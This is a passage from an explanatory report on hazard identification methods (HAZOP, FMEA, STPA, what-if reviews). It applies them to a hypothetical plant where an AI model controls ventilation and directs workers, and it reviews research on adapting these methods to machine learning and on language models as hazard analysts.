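| Part of | Only two fans slow down | Someone left two on manual control | Uneven airflow, perhaps a stagnant corner | None |
| Reverse | Fans slow down as vapour rises | The log blames high readings on faulty sensors | A worker at the filter could pass out | Same program, but it allows half speed |
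| Other than | Hall B's fans slow down instead | Wrong hall in the log | Workers in hall B breathe more vapour | Same program |

The last column shows how much the plant relies on one program. That program uses the same sensors as the assistant, so if residue makes the sensor above the filter read low, both use the same wrong reading. The NSW Department of Planning warns about such shared causes of failure in computer-controlled plants, where the failure of one input/output card can remove several channels of control and information at once. It suggests a separate study of the control system, sometimes called a CHAZOP, which can lead to remedies such as two independent systems or hard-wired circuits for key controls.

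None of the seven guide words refers to time. A team that kept strictly to the list could therefore miss a hazard such as the fans returning to full speed two minutes after the worker has opened the housing. The NSW Department of Planning offers its words only as examples, so the plant's team can add "early" and "late".

HAZOP can find hazards that arise while every part is working properly. The NSW guide includes a study of an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene. When the team considers "reverse flow", it notices that the distillation column draws in air as it cools after a shutdown, and that this air could form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start. The remedy is to bleed in nitrogen during shutdowns.

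However, the method depends on the design intent. Primatech argues that the standard guide words can generate any conceivable deviation, but that a team will miss scenarios if it does not define the intent fully. Many teams don't. *Design intent for hazard and operability studies* (Baybutt, 2014) reports that practitioners often take their parameters from a short checklist, which probably causes them to miss scenarios. A team in hall C that considered only flow, pressure and temperature would not discuss whether the hall was empty.

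The difficulty is worse for the assistant's phone messages because they have no exact design intent. Applying the guide word "reverse" to "give workers safe instructions" produces only "give workers unsafe instructions", which the team was already worried about before the meeting.

A HAZOP works node by node, so it may miss interactions between nodes, as NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, warns in *Hazard identification* (2025). If the fans in hall C slow down while the door to hall B is open, the change in airflow could carry vapour from one hall to the other, a hazard that fits in neither hall's worksheet. Primatech addresses this by adding "global" nodes that cover the whole process.

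### FMEA and the risk priority number

In an FMEA, the team lists each component and its function, the ways it can fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. It then scores every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect in advance. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a health-services paper, describes the final step as multiplying the three scores to get a risk priority number, or RPN:

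RPN = S × O × D

| Component and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log terminal: records who is in the hall | Loses an entry | Network fault | Fans stay at half speed while a worker opens the filter, which could kill her | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Fan speed controller: changes speed on command | Stays at full speed | Sticking relay | Hall C gets cold and draughty | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
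| Gas sensor above the filter: measures vapour | Reads too low | Residue on the sensing element | No warning of a leak | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |

The lost log entry and the sticking relay both score 60, though of the two only the lost entry could kill someone. The sensor that fails to warn of a leak scores 48, below the draught. A team working down the list from the top would fix the relay before the sensor.

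The same thing happens with many other scores, because three scores from 1 to 10 make 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products. For example, 24 combinations give a product of 60, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

A deeper problem is that the scores are ranks, which put outcomes in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. An article in Quality Digest calls multiplying such scores an invalid operation for this reason. If the team had given the cold hall a severity of 4 instead of 3, the cold hall would still rank far below a death, but the relay would score 80 and overtake the lost log entry. With a severity of 2, the relay would score 40 and fall behind. The team's priorities would therefore depend on how it happened to number the mild end of the scale.

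Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, describes teams that work on whichever problem has the largest RPN. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) describes the method as well documented and easy to apply, but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Ranking by RPN is understandably appealing because a long FMEA needs some kind of order. Sorting by severity first, and using the other two scores only to order failures of equal severity, would avoid the worst results and at least put the log terminal and the sensor above the relay.

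A second limit of FMEA, which better arithmetic can't remove, is that the team considers failures one at a time. According to the NSW Department of Planning, the method is not effective at finding combinations of equipment failures that lead to accidents. If the log loses an entry but the sensor works, the assistant speeds up the fans when the sensor detects the vapour, though perhaps too late. If the sensor reads low but the log is correct, the fans run at full speed throughout. The worksheet has a row for each of these failures but no row for both together, in which case the fans stay at half speed and nobody gets a warning.

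Listing pairs of failures as well is hardly practical. The plant's 40 sensors, 12 fans and 60 phones, with one failure mode each, have 112 possible single failures, 6,216 possible pairs and 227,920 possible groups of three.

FMEA suits the assistant in one respect. In the version that the NSW Department of Planning describes, the team works out the consequences of any possible component failure without having to establish its cause. The team can therefore list "sends a fan speed that is too low" before anyone understands why the model would do that, although the team has no maintenance records from which to score the occurrence. But the list would probably omit the hall B case, where the assistant sent two workers into real gas, because a correct sensor reading is not a failure mode.

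FMEA and HAZOP thus start from different points in the same accident. Németh and Cameron (2018), in *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems*, explain that an FMEA team starts with a failed component and traces its effects on the system's function, while a HAZOP team starts with a function that has gone wrong and traces its causes and consequences. They describe a method that combines the two, which Seligmann and colleagues tested on the design of a benzene-processing unit. Németh and Cameron report that the combined method covered hazards better than either method alone.

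### Checklists and what-if reviews

A checklist is the easiest way to use other people's experience. An engineer who compares hall C with a ventilation checklist will be reminded of low-airflow alarms, blocked inlets and power cuts. If the checklist predates software like the assistant, it probably won't mention a program that slows the fans while someone is inside. NOPSEMA recommends checklists only as a final check on other studies, since they tend to miss hazards specific to one site and don't encourage people to look for hazards that aren't listed. It takes a similar view of accident records, because each recorded incident is one of a vast range of possible incidents, most of which may never happen.

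In a what-if review, the team answers prepared questions about possible upsets. For hall C, these might include "What if someone enters without writing in the log?" and "What if the door to hall B is open when the fans slow down?" The second question involves an interaction between two nodes. NOPSEMA considers what-if reviews better than HAZOP at finding such interactions, though generally less detailed. The questions often come from past experience, so the method shares some of the weaknesses of a checklist.

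Unstructured brainstorming is even less systematic, but it sometimes reveals obscure hazards that the systematic methods miss. NOPSEMA therefore suggests using it to supplement those methods.

### Choosing a method and a team

The choice of method depends mostly on where the team expects problems. NOPSEMA suggests task analysis, which is similar to job hazard analysis, where the work is procedural or human error dominates. It suggests HAZOP for a process that engineers can draw on a piping and instrument diagram, and FMEA where they need to know how particular equipment, such as a gas detector, fails. HAZOP is less suitable for mechanical breakdown and for external events such as dropped objects. If an accident would take several failures together, a fault tree may help. This diagram works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, so someone has to think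 of the accident first.

*Process Systems Risk Management*, a textbook, stresses that no single tool can identify the full range of hazards. A reasonable plan for hall C would combine a HAZOP of the fan controls, an FMEA of the sensors and the log system, and a job hazard analysis of each task the assistant has changed. A short what-if review could then cover interactions between halls, followed by a checklist.

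Some companies also set the level of effort in advance. In the procedure of Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian utility, a trained facilitator must lead the study if, for example, the work involves process fluids above 200 psi or hydraulic tools above 2,000 psi. For minor design changes or work on isolated energy sources, the project team may lead its own study without formal training. Pressure thresholds make sense for equipment, but they do not cover new software that slows a fan. A plant with similar rules should therefore also require a trained facilitator for any change in what controls the safety equipment.

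According to the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS Online page *HAZOP*, ICI developed the method partly because it found that the quality of its earlier reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team. The quality of a HAZOP still depends on the team. The NSW Department of Planning recommends five to eight people, including the designers, the person who will run the plant and an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. Primatech also recommends including maintenance staff and a senior engineer who has never worked on the process, to counter groupthink.

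The plant's team could consist of:

- an independent chair and a technically trained note-taker
- a worker who changes the filters, preferably from the night shift
- a control-room operator and a maintenance technician
- the engineers responsible for the ventilation and the instruments
- someone from the assistant's supplier who knows what information the model receives

NOPSEMA advises judging contributions by knowledge, not seniority. In this room, the filter worker may be the only one who knows that people often fill in the log after the job instead of before it.

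The team also needs enough time. Primatech estimates two hours for a simple node, two to four for a medium one and four to six or more for a complex one. At three hours each, three ventilation nodes and ten kinds of message would take 39 hours, or about ten half-day sessions. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) lists too little time as one of the two common reasons he has seen for poor studies. If the schedule is too short, he recommends that the team study the most important systems properly and record what it left out, because a quick "mini" HAZOP is no substitute.

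The other common reason is that nobody reviewed the design beforehand, so the team spends the meeting working out whether the design will function instead of trying to break it. Feltoe also describes the designer who answers every deviation with "that can't happen". He suggests opening the meeting by assuming that the design does its job perfectly and asking the designer to help the team break it. He also suggests giving a dominant personality a job such as taking notes.

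### What a poor worksheet looks like

A poor worksheet can have every cell filled in. The two versions below describe the same hazard in hall C.

| Column | Poor entry | Better entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Worker exposed to gas | Fans stay at half speed while someone is in the hall |
| Cause | AI error | She did not write in the log, so the assistant treated the hall as empty |
| Consequence | Injury | Vapour builds up when she opens the filter, and she may pass out |
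| Safeguard | Training | Portable gas meter; the automatic half-speed minimum does not help here |
| Action | Monitor | Fit a door switch that sets the fans to full speed: instrument engineer, by 1 March |

The poor version starts by putting a consequence in the deviation column. Primatech describes the same mistake among beginners, who write "leak" when the deviation is that someone fitted the wrong gasket. The team can then easily overlook how the wrong gasket came to be fitted.

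"AI error" is too general to act on. NOPSEMA says the same of "corrosion", and wants the record to show where it can occur, in what circumstances and how fast. It also wants the underlying cause, such as the wrong material or a missed inspection. In hall C, the underlying cause is that the assistant depends on a log that people forget to fill in.

Some faults in a worksheet are omissions. NOPSEMA advises against dropping a hazard just because a control already exists, since controls deteriorate and people may neglect one if they don't know why it matters. Teams often save time by recording only the problems that need action. The NSW Department of Planning accepts this in most cases, but wants teams to record existing safeguards even where no further action is necessary, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance. If the plant's worksheet doesn't mention the half-speed program, an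 engineer could delete it two years later to save heat.

Even a good worksheet is of limited use if the plant's operators don't consult it. Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP* that operators usually have no insight into the results for their own plant and sometimes have no access to them.

### Whether the conventional tools are enough

In their review *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) examined whether the conventional tools are sufficient. They say HAZOP and FMEA are recognised worldwide in process safety but present many challenges, including the effort they take, their repetitiveness, and their reliance on people to imagine failures. They conclude that hazard identification is the weakest link in risk assessment and that the existing methods "do not guarantee completeness".

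Németh and Cameron summarise the recurring problems with HAZOP from that review. A company could fix some of them, such as poor documentation and teams that lose focus in long studies, with more time and better staff. Others seem harder to fix. For example, a team may fail to assess how plant, people and procedures interact, and spending more hours on separate nodes won't necessarily help. The hazards of hall C come largely from such interactions, between a worker's habits, a log, a sensor and a fan command.

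The evidence from accidents is suggestive but rough. Németh and Cameron, citing a study by Jarvis and Goddard of 100 losses of more than $50 million each between 1996 and 2015, link hazard analysis to 7 percent of the losses that involved mechanical integrity failures and 28 percent of the others, but give 48 percent for the two groups together. A combined share can't be higher than both of its parts, so the figures must be counting different things, and it would be unwise to rely on any of them. Park, Bansod and colleagues (2017), in *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, note that catastrophes continue even after companies have reviewed potential scenarios with the usual tools. That alone doesn't show that the tools missed anything, because a company can identify a hazard and still fail to control it.

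Automation has helped less than its developers hoped. Cameron and colleagues find that attempts to semi-automate HAZOP do not seem fully satisfactory. Pasman and Rogers, two of those colleagues, describe one system that roughly halved the time a study took, and another for which only about 10 to 30 percent of the scenarios produced were correct and useful. They also relay a warning from Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present at HAZOP's beginnings, that a team member may know of a serious hazard that no one could read from the plant's diagrams. These attempts mostly predate language models, so they are weak evidence of what current AI could contribute.

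Cameron and colleagues argue that only a "system approach", which covers plant, people and procedures together, can provide completeness. This is a convincing criticism of studying the parts separately. But considering the whole system, though it may be necessary for a complete list, is not sufficient, because the analysts still have to imagine what could happen. Pasman and Rogers are more cautious in their own paper. They accept that uncertainty remains even after a laborious HAZOP, and want companies to keep learning from near misses and upsets. They also point to Nancy Leveson at MIT, who treats safety as a control problem and developed STPA, in which analysts examine how each control action could be unsafe even when every component works correctly.

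## Adapting the listing methods to machine learning

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, suits cases like the one in hall B, where the assistant sent two workers to replace a gas sensor that was working properly. Researchers have applied STPA to several machine-learning systems and have also adapted HAZOP and FMEA for machine learning.

### The four stages of STPA

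*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the method in four stages. In the first, analysts ask what the people involved could lose, draw the system boundary, and list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system. For the plant, one loss is a worker's life or health, and a matching hazard is "a worker is in a hall with dangerous vapour". The list stays short at this stage because it leaves out how each state comes about.

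The analysts then draw a control diagram. A controller is any person, organisation or program that makes decisions about a process. It sends control actions to the process, gets feedback from it, and bases its decisions on a picture of the process called a process model. The assistant controls the 12 fans and, in practice, many movements of the 60 workers. Its feedback consists of the sensor readings, the shift log and the workers' replies. The plant's managers, who set its instructions, and the supplier, who can replace its underlying model, appear above it in the diagram.

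In the third stage, the analysts take each control action and look for conditions that would make it unsafe. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways this can happen. The controller may fail to give the action, give it when it causes a hazard, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. A complete entry includes the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard.

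Finally, the analysts work out why a controller might act unsafely. Common reasons are missing feedback and a process model that doesn't match reality. The analysts call these explanations loss scenarios and turn them into safety requirements.

### One instruction, four ways to be unsafe

Suppose the control action is the message "Go into hall B and replace the gas sensor". A message takes only a moment to send, so its duration here means how long the instruction stays in force. The entries are invented.

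| How it is unsafe | Context | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The sensor has failed and reads zero | Vapour builds up undetected, and workers walk into it |
| Given | The reading is high because the gas is real | Two workers walk into the vapour |
| Given at the wrong time | The fans have not yet cleared vapour from an earlier job | The workers breathe vapour that would have been gone ten minutes later |
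| Wrong duration | Vapour starts to rise during the repair, and the assistant does not withdraw the instruction | The workers finish the job instead of leaving |

Only the first row requires a broken part. The other three can occur while the sensors read correctly, the phones deliver the message and the model behaves as usual. The second row is the hall B case, which had no natural place in an FMEA but has one in STPA, because the analyst has to ask when an ordinary instruction would be dangerous.

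The fourth stage explains the second row. The log had made a sensor fault seem more likely in the assistant's process model, and the assistant had no feedback that could tell a faulty sensor from real gas. This is why someone outside the hall must first confirm that there is no gas. An engineer who later wonders whether this rule is worth the trouble can consult the written chain from the loss to the rule.

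Even an accurate output can be dangerous. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) describe a lane-keeping system that correctly measures its distance from lane markings that road workers have removed. The car may then drift into the next lane. In another example, an automated aircraft has learned that banking left avoids collisions, which is true in many situations. But when another aircraft suddenly approaches head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so banking left could be catastrophic. Either system could score perfectly on a test that measures only accuracy. Smith, Denney and Pai propose looking for such cases in addition to doing an FMEA.

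### What the analyst still has to imagine

STPA provides a space for the context, but someone has to think of what goes there, including the important words in the second row of the table, "the gas is real". A team could instead write "given when the hall is on fire", agree that this would be unsafe, and move on to the next action without discussing the log.

The assistant's phone messages are also hard to list because they are open-ended. The team can sort them into, say, ten kinds and examine each in four ways, which makes 40 entries. But a message such as "the reading in hall B is probably a fault" isn't an instruction and may not fit any of the ten kinds, yet a worker who reads it could still decide to enter the hall.

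A full table therefore shows that the team considered every kind of message it had thought of, in all four ways. A brainstorming session can't show that much, but readers still learn little from the table about how many dangerous contexts are missing. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their version of STPA can't force an analyst to be exhaustive. They argue that writing down the losses first at least makes an omission visible, so that others can challenge it. They also suggest choosing several analysts who differ from one another, having them work on the same system, and comparing their lists.

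### Tracing hazards back to training

Most analysts who have used STPA on machine-learning systems have looked only at the system in operation. Of the 31 papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues, only two also modelled the system's development. Studying operation is usually enough to find the cause of a problem with a fan, but a problem with a trained model may come from a choice somebody made about the data a year earlier.

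Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, address this by treating model development as a production line. Several of them developed this version of FMEA at the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics. It has eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and lists typical failures and remedies for each. For example, if data collection takes too long, the seasons may change and the model may learn from out-of-date information. The remedy is to specify the season, place and weather when requesting the data. This could matter in hall C, where the fans run differently in winter.

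The main benefit is that the cause column names something an engineer can fix instead of "AI error". But the method finds mistakes in how people built the model, and the hall B case could occur without any such mistake. The method also keeps the risk priority number and its ranking problems.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) also extends HAZOP. It divides a system into three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find a dock. At the top level, "no action" leads to an erratic path, and one possible cause is that the model misidentifies an object. The team may find wrongly labelled training images at the second level, and at the third, an unsuitable setting that makes a layer lose part of the image. Problems at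 the lower two levels count as latent hazards because they can't hurt anyone until they affect the vehicle.

They also add the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed". "Perturbed" refers to data that an outside attacker has altered, and is probably the most useful addition for the plant because none of the seven words in the hall C worksheet refers to deliberate interference. Applying it to the shift log quickly raises the question of who could enter a false fault report. Connecting the levels is harder. One of their techniques is to look for the same guide word at two levels, but they admit that this works only in the ideal case where the experts choose identical words.

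After their survey, Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which makes comparable changes to STPA by adding control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside the model. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. An ordinary STPA can find that the system fails to brake. The extra loops let analysts trace the failure to a developer who left a secondary goal out of the reward, or to a layer that extracts too little information from its input.

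The DeepSTPA paper compares its method with a published STPA of emergency braking, and rates hazard coverage as "partially" for the older method and "comprehensively" for DeepSTPA. These ratings are self-assessments and don't measure how many of the real hazards either analysis found. A diagram with more control actions can be expected to yield more unsafe ones. The paper also rates DeepSTPA as slower and more complex.

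*From Silos to Systems* leaves the inside of the model alone and looks at the organisations around it. Rismani and colleagues developed their adaptation, called PHASE, from three cases: a system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. At each stage of STPA they changed something:

| Stage | Change | At the plant |
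| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses and hazards | Include social losses, such as lost privacy, and draw boundaries around development and use | Workers may lose privacy if managers track them by phone |
| Control diagram | Allow a part to change roles | Advice becomes control if supervisors punish workers who ignore it |
| Unsafe control actions | Include poor design decisions and bad coordination between teams | The supplier announces a new model after installing it |
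| Loss scenarios | Include abilities that change after an update | A new version starts giving advice about entering tanks |

The second change seems the most valuable. In the sepsis case, the system formally only supports the doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on its alarms, the system effectively controls part of their work. Even if the model passes an accuracy check, a doctor who trusts it too much or misreads an alarm could still make the wrong diagnosis.

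The plant can do much of a PHASE analysis itself, because its managers know who gives orders to whom. But it depends on the supplier to analyze most of the eleven development steps and the layers of any model it doesn't own.

### What happened when people tried these methods

Much of the evidence on whether practitioners would use these methods comes from interviews. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for ten. The order of the two methods alternated between interviews.

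Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. They thought FMEA covered too little of how people would use a system, and that STPA covered this better but would require more training and coordination. Several doubted that either would work for a model with no defined use. Some also saw no sensible way to divide the model itself into parts. A research scientist explained that in larger models the functions are spread through the network, without clear boundaries between them. This is a problem for any method that assigns separate functions to separate layers.

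The main obstacle that participants described was organisational. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment could delay a launch. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of willingness to use the methods than of the methods' effectiveness. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Martelaro and others, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. The two studies disagree less than that conclusion suggests, because both found that weak incentives and the pace of the industry hinder the use of these tools, and Martelaro and others still considered such frameworks necessary.

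The same research group then applied FMEA and STPA to a system that generates images from text (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the ML Model*). They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators. The lead author applied each method to three parts of the system's life, spending 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

| Part examined | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
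| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the system might be unable to depict what artists from those groups asked for. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed before. STPA also identified failures between teams. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. An FMEA of the filtering steps had no natural row for this kind of failure.

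The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The analysts left out some steps and control actions, and one person might list "filter fails" as a single entry where another would list five. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to another. Nobody had a complete list of the system's hazards for comparison. The study does show that someone without ten years of safety experience or detailed knowledge of the model can find plausible new hazards in a day or two.

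*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a small trial of STPA to companies that develop the most advanced models and have no structured method of their own. One or two people would analyse a single threat after training, which takes a few weeks for people who already work in system safety. The paper also urges developers to state in their published safety frameworks which method of hazard analysis they use.

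### Whether machine learning needs new methods

Workplace safety specialists have proposed building on their existing knowledge of hazards. In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) imagines a chemical factory where software controls the ventilation and directs workers through their phones, much like the plant with the assistant. He calls for a science of "algorithmic hygiene", modelled on industrial hygiene, that would link the characteristics of trained algorithms to familiar types of occupational hazard.

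Sadowski's central claim is that software cannot directly create a new physical, chemical or biological hazard because it has no physical substance. It can only change the risk from existing hazards. The assistant, for example, sent people towards solvent that was already in hall B. Sadowski makes an exception for psychosocial hazards, which software can create directly by changing how people work. A worker who receives unexplained orders from a phone all day may suffer from stress even if every order is safe.

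The characteristics he links to these hazards include poor training data, too much or too little trust in the algorithm, mistrust between workers and managers, changes in skills, and weak cybersecurity. These give specific things to check in a smart ventilation system. The developers may have trained it on data from dry California, while the customer runs it in humid Florida. Its cameras may fail to recognise some workers. People may override a fan setting that looks strange but is protecting them.

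Sadowski argues that established methods still work when the assessor knows nothing about the algorithm. An assessor can measure the air before and after a new ventilation system is installed, read incident reports and talk to workers. He compares the situation to nanotechnology, where safety researchers made progress once they recognised that nanomaterials are chemicals. His framework rests on an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and he says research in this area is at an early stage. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025), a summary for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, presents the framework as a starting point.

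*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis* takes nearly the opposite position. Qi and colleagues write that the new character of machine learning makes conventional methods, including HAZOP, obsolete. Their solution weakens this claim. It revises HAZOP substantially, adding two levels and five guide words, but a team trained in HAZOP would recognise every step.

Sadowski is right that the types of harm at the plant are still poisoning, fire, injury and stress, which an experienced hygienist knows more about than most software developers do. He is less convincing on how much ordinary measurements can detect. They suit the fans, because bad ventilation shows up in the air every day, but they can easily miss a rare lethal message. Suppose the assistant sends 900 messages a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous (both figures are invented). An assessor who watched for 30 days would have about a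 76 percent chance of seeing no dangerous message at all.

The plant can keep its listing methods but has to change their inputs. The analysis should include the log, the supplier's updates and the contexts of each message, none of which a hygienist would have had reason to include ten years ago.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Much of the difficulty is in thinking of situations, so it makes sense to ask a language model for more of them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o for an STPA of a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 with human supervision.

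Some of the hazards were obvious, such as incorrect output. The researchers say they would not have anticipated others, such as recommendations of trails in ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions, without such a systematic analysis. The model helped mainly by working through 145 losses one by one, which few people would do. But a list of 1,159 hazards is too long to read easily, and merging them can remove details that matter. "The assistant gives a wrong instruction" would cover the hall B case without helping anyone prevent it. Hong and colleagues offer the app example as an illustration and did not check what share of the app's real hazards the 50 represent. They also warn that developers may rely on the model too much.

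In *SAFARI*, a much larger test from September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues gave nine language models cases from a set of 3,000 that car-safety engineers had analysed in real projects. All involved the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. The models had to describe the danger and then rate the risk under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions.

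The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.95 out of 1 when they received three worked examples. They were poor at explaining how the malfunction would cause harm in the specific situation, where the best score was 0.2, and the error analysis found that they often left out critical context. This is worrying because a reader who is short of time may accept a description that names the right victims and sounds plausible but gets the sequence of events wrong.

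Their risk ratings were also weak. The best model scored 0.261 on a measure that gives each risk class equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect classification. Asking the models to reason step by step generally made the ratings worse. Among cases that called for a safety rating, the share that the models put in the lowest class, which requires only ordinary quality management, rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models are better suited to exploring and documenting hazards than to assessing risk on their own. Newer models may do better. The test supplied the malfunction in every case, so it didn't measure how well a model finds a hazard that nobody has mentioned.

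*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists the familiar problems with language-model tools of this kind: they cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, write requirements too vague to test, and keep no record of how they reached a result. Someone who tampers with the system description can also steer the analysis. At the plant, a false entry in the shift log could do this if the team pastes the log into the tool.

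They responded by applying STPA to the analysis tool itself and turning the results into 29 principles for it to follow. The 21 principles about the content of the analysis raised the tool's average safety score on 20 adversarial tests by 79 percent. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The tool also creates a cell for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each cell or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from overlooking a combination, but it still has to identify the right context for each one.

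### Whether the analyst shares the assistant's blind spots

The plant has particular reason to be careful because the system under assessment is also a language model. Separately developed models often learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If the assistant dismisses a high reading because of a run of earlier sensor faults, a second model reviewing the same log may fail to flag the dismissal.

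The closest evidence comes from Tetteh and colleagues, who had their tool analyse its own design. A pair of strong Claude models produced text matching all eight principles for running such a tool, such as keeping records and resisting tampered input. A weaker pair matched only three. This suggests that models can recognise weaknesses in systems of their own kind, and that stronger models do it better. However, the instructions already contained the principles, and a program counted matches by looking for particular wording. The experiment did not directly test whether a model misses hazards it would itself cause.

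A model from another company may help, though probably less than it seems, since its training text is likely to overlap with the first model's. The two lists are also hard to compare. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared analyses by different models, their software reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words worked better but still missed many paraphrases, so a person should check any figure for agreement between models.

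The filter worker and the control-room operator are more independent than any second model. They should write their own list before they see the model's, because after reading a long, fluent list they could easily believe that nothing is missing. The team can then look up every standard the model cites and reject any entry that omits where the hazard arises or what triggers it.

The plant can also test the model directly by giving it the shift log up to the day before the hall B incident, without mentioning what happened next, and asking what could go wrong when someone replaces a gas sensor. If the model treats the high readings as faults, it shares the assistant's blind spot. One correct answer would prove little, so the team should repeat the test with other near misses from the plant's records.

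## How many hazards the lists miss

Cameron and colleagues concluded that existing methods do not guarantee completeness, but they did not establish how much the methods miss. Nobody has a full count of the hazards present, so researchers measure completeness against a substitute, such as the combined lists of several teams, a set of accident reports or the opinion of a panel. Their estimates of completeness range from about 5 percent to 100 percent. None of these figures applies to hazard lists in general, but the studies do show that people miss some kinds of hazard much more often than others.

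### Comparing analysts with one another

Critics often called safety analyses incomplete. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, objected that these critics had no sound basis for this, because there had been little scientific evaluation of the methods. His Finnish doctoral dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), was an early attempt to evaluate HAZOP and work safety analysis, which is similar to job hazard analysis. He compared the findings of independent analysts who studied the same object in parallel, then compared each method with other methods and with actual accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) report his figures for HAZOP in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, a paper about a British defence project.

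| Measure | Substitute for "all hazards" | Result for HAZOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Everything that all the teams in the experiment found | 100 percent for hazards in one of three studies, but as low as 50 percent once he included deviations and constant underlying factors |
| Coverage | Everything found in the experiment that HAZOP is meant to look for | 89 percent |
| Validity | Hazards that appear in accident reports | 71 percent |

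The coverage figure excludes hazards outside HAZOP's scope. If a HAZOP team in hall C missed the heavy lift during the filter change, the team's coverage figure would stay the same, even though a worker could hurt her back.

Reliability, the share of the combined list that each team found, measures how much the teams agree. In an invented example, two teams study hall B. One lists 30 hazards and the other 25, and together they list 40 different ones, so their reliability is 75 and 62.5 percent. If the hall contains 60 hazards, their completeness is 50 and 42 percent. Two teams that listed the same half of the hazards and missed the rest would both score 100 percent for reliability. Even two teams whose lists had nothing in common would average 50 percent.

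Hiring more experienced analysts may not solve the problem. According to Caseley and colleagues, the most experienced person in one of Suokas's cases found the fewest hazards. In another case, analysts missed over 40 percent of the hazards in one subsystem. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search procedures, which resemble a heuristic more than an algorithm. For example, the guide word "reverse" only suggests where to look, and what a team finds depends on its members.

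### Comparing methods with accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used a larger set of accidents and disturbances. They collected 51 descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which factors contributing to these events each method would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The four methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (for finding mistakes in operators' actions) and the management oversight and risk tree, or MORT (for finding weaknesses in how an organisation manages safety).

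Overall, the methods would have identified 55% of the contributors. The share was 66% for physical contributors, 49% for human ones, and 33% for those involving management and information. The last figure is surprisingly low given that MORT was designed to examine management. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover such factors mainly in general terms, without identifying what went wrong in the particular incident. At the plant, the entry "poor communication" would be correct, but nobody could learn from it that people often fill in the shift log after the job.

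The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. The hall B case was a misdiagnosis, because the assistant mistook real gas for a sensor fault.

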